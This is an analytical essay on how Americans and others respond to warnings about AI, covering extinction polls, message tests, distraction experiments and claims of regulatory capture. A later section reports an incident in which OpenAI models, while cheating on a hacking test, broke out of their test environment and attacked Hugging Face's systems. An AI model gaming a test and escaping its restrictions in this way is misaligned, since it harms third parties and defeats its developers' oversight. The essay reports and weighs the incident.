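Newcomers to the topic changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512. Kestin and Soares present this as a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1. This slightly overstates the evidence, since they compare chance with whichever alternative fits the data best, but luck is still a poor explanation. Luck could more easily explain the fall among experts, which comes from two people.

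It is unclear what caused the change, because the study had no control group. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may want to agree with him, even anonymously, and those who found him unconvincing may have left without filling in the second survey. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only afterwards, when people who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known little. Soares, who was the speaker, also co-wrote the book and the study.

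Above all, the audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The audience's starting estimate was also far above the 5% median that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that didn't ask them to assume nobody would intervene. The study is reasonable evidence that a direct argument can move interested newcomers by about ten points for at least an hour. How it would affect people who wouldn't have attended is unknown, and nobody in the study heard a milder version of the talk for comparison.

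### Two polls in September 2026

Six months later, two national polls measured the same fear. Both came after an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and warnings about rogue AI agents appeared in the news.

The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Together these make 63%, which news reports rounded to two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) adds that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline overstates the result, because Public First asked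 people to rate the size of the risk and didn't ask whether it frightened them. The poll's wording is also ambiguous, because a person might be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting that it will.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were "not concerned at all". The wording is about as mild as such a question can be, since it has two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and mentions a threat to survival rather than extinction.

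Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those asked, 52% said humans and 33% said AI agents. So many of the 73% may have been thinking of something like a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. That fits the comparison with nuclear weapons better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which the AI itself is the danger.

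Other polls used stricter wordings and got much lower figures. A 2026 YouGov survey found that 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

| Poll | Question | Result |
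|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concern that a technology "will cause the end of the human race" | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Jain, May and June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
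| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% chose robots or AI |

AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Yet fewer people were concerned about technology in general than about AI, so the wording probably accounts for a good part of the gap, though the polls also differ in date and sample. A campaigner who quotes the 73% and a sceptic who quotes the 16% are both citing real polls, but neither figure is the definitive share of Americans who fear extinction.

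YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. The Politico poll found a gap in the same direction, with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. But in the 2025 list of likely causes, Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats, by 18% to 12%. This may be because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

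### High concern, low priority

In an earlier YouGov poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, one in ten Americans was at least somewhat concerned about all nine, and 25% were concerned about an alien invasion. A pollster who asks only about AI will therefore count some people who would say they are concerned about almost any danger.

In Jain's survey, voters had to choose their two top issues, and only 6% chose AI. Although 27% thought extinction was likely, more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) had other priorities. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and chose AI, so roughly two-thirds of those who chose AI must have had some other reason.

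"Don't care" in the title is unfair to some of these voters, who might rank AI third on their list. Voters also have ordinary reasons to rank it low: they have rent to pay this month, few candidates offer a choice on AI, and one voter can do very little about superintelligence. Fox News reports that 86% of voters were extremely or very concerned about inflation and 80% about gas prices. Far fewer were that concerned about AI, though concern about it had grown.

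Jain argues that the danger from AI will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and compares this to how they responded to the loss of abortion rights. Polls before 2022 didn't show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected those rights, would hurt Republicans, because people reacted only once it had happened. The same may be true of AI-related job losses or cyberattacks. But for those who fear extinction, an event that made the danger real to everyone might come too late for the public's reaction to help.

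### Does the blunt wording cost credibility?

Rethink Priorities suggests that the word "extinction" may make a warning more severe but less plausible. Someone who could believe that AI might do terrible damage may find the claim of extinction absurd and stop listening. Warnings of extinction rank low in some message tests, which is consistent with this. An unhedged book title makes the warning even easier to reject, because a critic who thinks there is a 30% chance of everyone dying can truthfully say that the book is wrong, even though a 30% chance would be intolerable.

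Bareis and colleagues object to the claim itself as well as its presentation. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold assertions with little support, including many that tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. They want regulators to focus on how companies build and use AI now, and they cite critics who think talk of extinction diverts attention from that, a version of the distraction hypothesis. The complaint about consciousness is good, but the review is a weaker guide to the best case for concern because Bareis and colleagues left out the books and online essays where, as they acknowledge, most of this debate takes place.

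Defenders of blunt language reply that softening it misleads people. Soares argued in a 2025 essay that people who fear AI should say what they believe, partly because listeners take a concern less seriously when the speaker seems embarrassed by it. If a doctor thinks a tumour will almost certainly kill a patient but calls it "something to keep an eye on", the patient may well put off the operation. Similarly, a politician who hears that AI "poses risks" from someone who wants a ban will probably think of safety standards instead.

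The argument is strong coming from Yudkowsky, who puts the chance of extinction above 90%. But someone who puts it at 5% or 10% and repeats the book's title because it gets attention would mislead people in the opposite direction. For them, "could" is accurate. Much of the quarrel over tone is a disagreement about probability, and the 2023 statement avoided it with wording that both groups could sign.

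There is little evidence on whether blunt warnings persuade people. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. But executives who say "could" are a different case from authors who say "everyone dies". To compare the two wordings, researchers would need to give two random groups the same article under different headlines, then ask them and a control group how believable they found the danger and what they wanted done about it.

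## Jobs and children before catastrophe

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors wrote that talk of doom, like a magician's sleight of hand, draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They added that it suits technology companies, because the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Emily Bender, who helped to coin "stochastic parrot", made a similar argument that year in *Scientific American* with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had warned in 2016 that misplaced fears about AI could divert effort from more useful work.

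The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that *Nature*'s editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price offers "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for this rule and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that seals could fail in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. In surveys, the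 median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction, which is 500,000 times higher than that limit.

One objection is that this rule lets anyone demand attention by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answers that the experts who worry about AI do not think the probability is tiny. This addresses the charge that extinction is too speculative to discuss, but not the complaint about attention, since a danger can deserve discussion and still draw attention away from others. Price thinks people should care about both kinds of risk, partly because decisions about today's systems limit what anyone can do about later ones. Researchers can test whether the public is able to care about both.

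### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic: existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic.

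People then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how far people who had read about existential risk differed from the control group. The adjusted P-values allow for the number of comparisons, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
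|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
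| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven figures for present harms are also positive, though they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In February, reading about extinction seems to have made people think AI was more capable of causing everyday harm.

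The exception is the 0.42-point fall in May, when people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened. This is plausible, since most harms look minor next to human extinction. The adjusted P-value misses the threshold by a thousandth, which is a poor reason to dismiss the result. A better reason is that Hoes and Gilardi asked a larger sample the same question in June and found a slight rise. By a rough calculation from the published P-values, the June results are compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, but hardly with one of 0.42. The experiments are therefore decent evidence against a large distraction effect, but they can't exclude a small one.

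The experiments also test only part of what *Nature*'s editors worried about. Someone rating two dangers separately can give both a high score, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The editors could be right about journalists, funders and politicians even if ordinary readers can worry about both dangers. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people about signing a petition and, in May, about AI policies, but their main results cover only the three ratings.

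In the June experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is hard to take literally if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. Perhaps people rated existential harms lower on every measure because they found the whole idea far-fetched.

### Six themes in order of appeal

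Many campaigners have decided that talking about extinction does little good, although these results could be taken as permission to continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that campaigners are now turning to social media videos to reach everyone else. It cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety.

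*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports Seismic's MaxDiff test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The test ran on 20 and 21 October 2025 with 1,063 Americans. Each person judged 15 random sets of four messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, and existential risk scored lowest. The researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make messages about it look unpopular.

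The theme of children was the most consistent, because its three messages did about equally well. It ranked second even among people who weren't parents. Americans over 65 responded most strongly to both jobs and children. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to the oldest people and to Trump voters, and those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among those aged 18 to 24.

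Each theme had three messages, so one unpopular message could lower a theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, people strongly disliked a message in which someone calls AI "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme might likewise have scored better with three different messages.

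A MaxDiff ranking can't support Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", because it only compares themes with each other. Suppose that 5% of people would contact their representative after reading nothing, 8% after reading about extinction and 10% after reading about jobs. Extinction would rank below jobs even though it had made people more likely to act, just as it would if it had done nothing or had put people off. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a control group and some record of what people did afterwards.

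Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the top-ranked theme, but rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore hold people's attention without giving them anything to ask of the government. The ranking is also a year old, and predates the rogue agents of 2026 and the polls that September in which most Americans said they were concerned about human survival.

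Randomised evidence from Britain is consistent with the ranking. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on LessWrong, draws on a preregistered trial by the research group Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act on different AI harms in March 2026. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a polemic against AI warnings, describes what may be the same study. It says that extinction messages largely failed, warfare and the environment did better, and job loss and harm to children moved people to act. The polemic welcomes the extinction message's failure and predicts many new messages about whichever harms test well.

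That suspicion has some basis. A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks only about jobs is hiding their reasons, which Nate Soares objects to when he asks people to say what they think. It isn't dishonest, though, for a campaigner to choose the more appealing of two things they believe.

### Does the thought of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they cling to their existing beliefs and reject the message. In a classic experiment on the theory, Americans who thought about their own death became more favourable to a writer who praised their country. Researchers at 21 laboratories repeated the experiment in a project called Many Labs 4 and found no such effect overall, though supporters of the theory contest the analysis. Trippenbach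 and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to warnings about AI.

Their own ranking of messages doesn't fit well with the theory that the thought of death makes people change the subject. Messages about weapons of mass destruction beat those about inequality, though these weapons are as deadly a subject as any. In focus groups on children, people also kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming deeply involved with chatbots.

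A simpler explanation in the same paper is that people engage with what they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child confiding in a chatbot, but nobody has experienced losing control of a superintelligence. Google search data fit this explanation. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of Raine's death in August 2025. *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, similarly reports that people meet AI through hiring tools, pricing systems and medical appointments, often without calling it AI, and that 74% expect it to reduce the number of jobs.

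If familiarity is the problem, better writing might solve it. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with short stories about AI, drafted with GPT-4 in 2023. The results suggest that vivid stories raise concern, especially when they show the danger through individual people. Extinction messages may have scored badly in Seismic's research because they were abstract. But the unpopular line about the therapist was also a small human story, and Seismic found that plain statements of risk did better than storytelling for both jobs and children. Nobody has yet compared equally vivid stories about extinction and losing a job.

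### Jobs in a "rigged" economy

Campaign advisers have already adopted the everyday themes. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for campaigns, focuses on jobs, energy bills and children. The most detailed research on the jobs message is *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides published in March 2026 by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats.

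In the firm's online surveys, 79% of Americans were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses, and 77% that AI would eliminate whole industries faster than new ones could appear. Fewer (56%) were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year. The share concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason should be at least as high, but it was only 52%, so mentioning AI probably raised the answers a little.

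In the surveys, 54% of respondents wanted the government to protect workers from AI by making sure there are new jobs, 17% wanted direct payments and 15% wanted no intervention. To pay for a programme, 49% preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI and 27% a tax on fortunes above $50 million. Trump voters also preferred the tax on AI companies, by 50% to 20%. But AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other over the previous year.

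Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 short political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026. Those with a populist message about AI did better than videos on other topics. One opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. It then promises a guaranteed new job, protected income of up to $250,000, free healthcare and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. It ends by accusing opponents of working "for the bots".

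Each video's score measured how much it increased support for Democrats. This measure is useful to a Democratic candidate, but a video could score well without making anyone more worried about AI or more supportive of a particular law. The promise of free healthcare may have caused much of the increase.

*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls the research "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat". Its best objection is to a question that asked people to choose between two priorities. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives so that America outcompetes the world, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%. But someone who wanted both had no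 suitable answer, and few people will pick an option that includes eliminating jobs. ITIF is also right that the forecast of 75% has no credible basis. The slides give no source for it, and a campaign that used it would be spreading a made-up number.

Other charges from ITIF are weaker. It says the firm primed people with the idea of an economy rigged for the elite and then treated their agreement as proof. But the question about rigging also offered the view that things are "mostly fair for everyone", which 26% chose, and the firm asked it in December 2025, months before the questions about AI and jobs. ITIF also accuses the firm of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% are optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic, but that finding is on the same slide as the more alarming ones. The slide also shows a finding that ITIF leaves out, that 18% were optimistic and 39%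 pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

The polls are therefore reasonable evidence that Americans want the AI industry to help pay for lost jobs, but weak evidence of how Americans would weigh that against growth or competition with China. They also leave open how public opinion changes when politicians take up AI as a campaign issue.

### Speeches and petitions in three countries

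*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 formed a control group, and the rest each read one short speech by a fictitious politician. The pessimistic speech forecast fewer jobs, worse conditions and lower wages, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The optimistic speech forecast new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote AI. A balanced speech combined the two.

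Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave reasons, and picked any policies they liked from a list of nine. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the speeches. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

| Speech | Politicians should intervene | Gives job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
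|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 |

In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, so a rise of 6.7 points from one short speech is substantial. But "intervene" is vague, and the effect largely disappeared when people chose specific policies. All three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education, so just reading about the subject may have been enough. The tone of the speech mattered more for a tax on robots, which readers of the pessimistic speech favoured more than readers of the optimistic one.

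The paper's full title claims that politicising AI "reduces mobilization potential". The optimistic and balanced speeches did reduce willingness to sign, but the pessimistic speech, which warned about jobs, left it about the same (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3). Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness by 6.7 points, which fits Seismic's finding about older Americans, though this was one of many subgroups. Battiston and colleagues describe their findings as similar in all three countries, but on intervention the pessimistic speech had an effect of 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, where the result could easily be due to chance.

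The survey also recorded what people did. Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, about 3%, signed one, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. The link came at the end of the survey, so some people may have lost patience. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about tests that rely on people saying which message would make them act, as Seismic's did.

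The effect on opinion didn't last either. When the researchers re-interviewed 2,991 people about two months later, support for intervention and for each policy no longer depended on which speech people had read. Trump's election and the fall of Germany's government in the meantime may have affected the result, and a real campaign would repeat its message many times. But nobody has shown that a warning about jobs changes opinions for longer than a few weeks.

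### From jobs and children to rules on catastrophe

People who hear about AI's effect on jobs mostly support policies about jobs, such as retraining, guaranteed work and taxes on AI companies. None of these would make a superintelligence safer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope the support will spread to other concerns about AI, much as separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political cause, the environment. They say public anger about a chatbot's role in a teenager's death could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would then also apply to systems that might cause a catastrophe.

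They say that this is "not automatic" and that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots. Some of their measures would carry over to catastrophic risks more easily than others. A whistleblower law protects an engineer who reports a dangerous weapons capability as well as one who reports harm to children. Testing is harder to transfer, because checking how a chatbot answers a distressed 14-year-old reveals little about whether an agent would hide its actions from the people supervising it. A law on consumer products would not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories.

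The website Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns about AI and found that one factor accounted for much of the variation, so people who worried about one harm tended to worry about the rest. Hoes and Gilardi, however, found that existential and present risks formed two distinct factors. These findings are compatible, because distinct kinds of worry can still tend to occur in the same people. But neither shows that making someone worry about jobs will make them worry about catastrophe, let alone support rules to prevent it.

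An experiment by the economist Abel Brodeur on another everyday concern comes closer. Negative messages about AI's environmental impact raised support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies. But people who want rules about AI's electricity use may not want rules about losing control of AI. None of the nine policies in Battiston and colleagues' survey dealt with catastrophic risk either. Their option for stronger regulation was about privacy, data collection, facial recognition and the spread of information.

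Hoes and Gilardi's data may already show whether concern about present harms spreads to existential risks. One of their groups read only about present harms and then rated existential ones. Their article estimates how existential headlines affected ratings of both kinds of risk, but not how headlines about present harms affected ratings of existential risk. The data are public, so anyone could run that comparison. It would not measure support for policies, though. To test that, researchers would have to give random groups a message about jobs, children or extinction, or no message, and then ask about measures such as licences for the most powerful models. A message that moves from present harms to future ones would also be worth testing, since conservatives and liberals both responded well to one in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

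Laws to protect children aren't necessarily easy to pass. In October 2025 Governor Newsom of California vetoed AB 1064, a bill to restrict companion chatbots for minors, saying that it might unintentionally ban them from using AI tools. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2*, this echoed lobbyists' argument that the bill would ban educational tools, and one group's advertisements had warned that it would "hurt classrooms". Both sides claimed to be defending children. Two weeks earlier Newsom had signed SB 53, which requires the developers of the most powerful models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 asked much less of companies than AB 1064 did, which may be why he signed it.

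## Warnings from company heads and from real incidents

Campaigners who talk about jobs or children can rely on harms that people have seen or can easily imagine, but those who talk about losing control of AI have to give listeners a reason to believe it could happen. Many point out that even the people building AI are afraid of it. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to say that something similar has already happened.

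### From Altman's blog to Amodei's essays

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk had said much the same a few months earlier. Neither man led an AI company at the time. That June, Altman told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In December he and Musk launched OpenAI as co-chairs.

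After that, Altman and Musk were both building the technology they warned about. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading for regulation. Musk signed that spring's letter calling for a six-month pause, and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. Two years later Altman told senators that it would be "disastrous" if companies needed the government's approval before releasing a model.

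Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. His January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" discusses AI that escapes human control, terrorists with biological weapons, AI-equipped dictators and mass unemployment. It also names AI companies as a possible danger, which Amodei admits is awkward for the head of one. By that autumn he was calling for the industry to slow down and writing about how governments could bring that about.

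Company heads who say they fear AI usually justify building it by saying that others will build it anyway, and less carefully. Listeners who don't accept this tend to conclude that the fear isn't real.

### Advertising and regulatory capture

Some people, including *Nature*'s editors, have suggested that the warnings are advertising, because talk of an all-powerful machine attracts investors. In February 2019 OpenAI said it would hold back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Critics called this a publicity stunt, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later without any disaster. But a similar announcement can be justified. In April 2026, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos to a vetted group of partners working on defence. That also brought publicity, but the model really could find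 and exploit flaws in widely used software.

Some invented numbers show how much the suspicion matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. She believes that company heads would issue warnings 60% of the time if it were and 20% of the time if it weren't. Once she hears a warning, her estimate should rise to

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

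Suppose a reader puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, and thinks company heads would issue warnings 60% of the time whether or not it is, because fear helps sell their products. A warning should then leave her estimate at 10%. She can reasonably ignore it, but she has no reason to become less worried than before. Many people seem to treat a suspicious motive as evidence that AI is safe.

The other suspicion is "regulatory capture". Economists use the term for regulators who end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. In arguments about AI it usually means that big companies ask for rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. If a licence costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends half. The investor Marc Andreessen made the accusation in June 2023, when he compared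 the heads of AI companies to the bootleggers in an old story about Baptists and bootleggers. Both groups supported bans on alcohol, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because a ban was good for business. Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Scientists who are worried about AI reply that many people with nothing to sell give the same warnings. When the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested in October 2023 that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with free models, Geoffrey Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. In Andreessen's terms, some of the people giving warnings are Baptists, who sincerely believe in the danger. The accusers have interests too, since Andreessen's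 firm invests in AI start-ups that would have to follow the rules. The companies' motives therefore can't explain all of the warnings, though this doesn't prove that the scientists are right about the danger.

A licence for every developer of powerful models could well protect the companies already in the lead. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, so it is hard to see how it shuts out start-ups. Alex Bores, who sponsored a similar New York law, the RAISE Act, says that lobbying by OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and others weakened its requirement to report incidents. If so, OpenAI and Marc Andreessen, one of the loudest critics of regulatory capture, both wanted less regulation. This suggests a different complaint, that some company heads warn about the danger in general terms and then resist particular rules.

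### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on the test and obtained information that helped them score higher.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026 and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited, but many people called the incident a "warning shot", and observers told Booth that it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The programmer Simon Willison titled his account *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*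 (2026).

Others think this makes the models sound too independent. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach separates what the models did from what the systems around them allowed, and denies that thousands of automated actions amount to a rogue AI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards for the test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited security at dozens of technology companies, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off.

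The disagreement is partly about whom to blame, and both sides can be right. Careless security explains how the models got out, but not why they attacked another company when all they had to do was take a test. The incident is good evidence that capable models will sometimes break through restrictions to get a high score, and that their developer may not stop them in time. It is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. As far as anyone has reported, the models weren't trying to gain power or harm anyone, so a speaker who cites the Hugging Face incident to warn of extinction needs further arguments.

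An incident also seems to avoid the suspicions about motive, since a company has little to gain from admitting that it attacked another one. But OpenAI's description of an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" sounds almost like advertising. Campaigners also depend on companies to reveal what happened, although in this case the victim had already gone public. California and New York require a report only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose this one. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

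### The dial tests of July and August 2026

Engagious ran two rounds of dial tests that included both kinds of evidence, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Conservative and liberal men and women listened to a case for regulating AI that began with problems they already knew about: jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. By the second round, the script then moved on to emerging problems, followed by three future ones: people using AI to cause a catastrophe, people using it to gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat on its own. It ended with what the government should do.

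In July the script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced that argument with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident as the example of an emerging problem. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture or fearmongering now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

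Most participants had not heard of the incident before, although OpenAI's admission had been in the news since a week before the first round. Campaigners who assume that everyone knows about such events are probably wrong.

Participants also responded to six specific proposals:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories must report worrying incidents.
- Companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
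- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

Even in July, people supported these measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. This seriously complicates using the Hugging Face story to win support for regulation. The story seems to have raised concern, but people had already accepted the policies for other reasons. It might still make them care more about the policies or vote based on them, but the dial tests didn't measure that.

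Specific measures were more popular than the general idea of "more regulation". Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and only grudgingly accepted a role for government, but were more receptive once they heard what the government would do. Liberals liked the measures too, although some expected companies to flout them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

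The argument that AI makes people dumber failed in July. People who used AI didn't believe it because they didn't think AI had made them dumber, though they did worry about children's education. The August script replaced it with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better, especially among liberals.

The August participants also brought up films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. People who warn about AI often try to avoid the comparison with *The Terminator*, but it came up in the same sessions in which participants came to find the danger believable. The August script included an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have prompted the comparisons.

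An opposing script about AI's benefits did poorly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious describes the script as full of weak arguments, so a stronger one might have done more to weaken the case for regulation.

How far does all this support replacing company heads with incidents? The two rounds differed in several ways at once:

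| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
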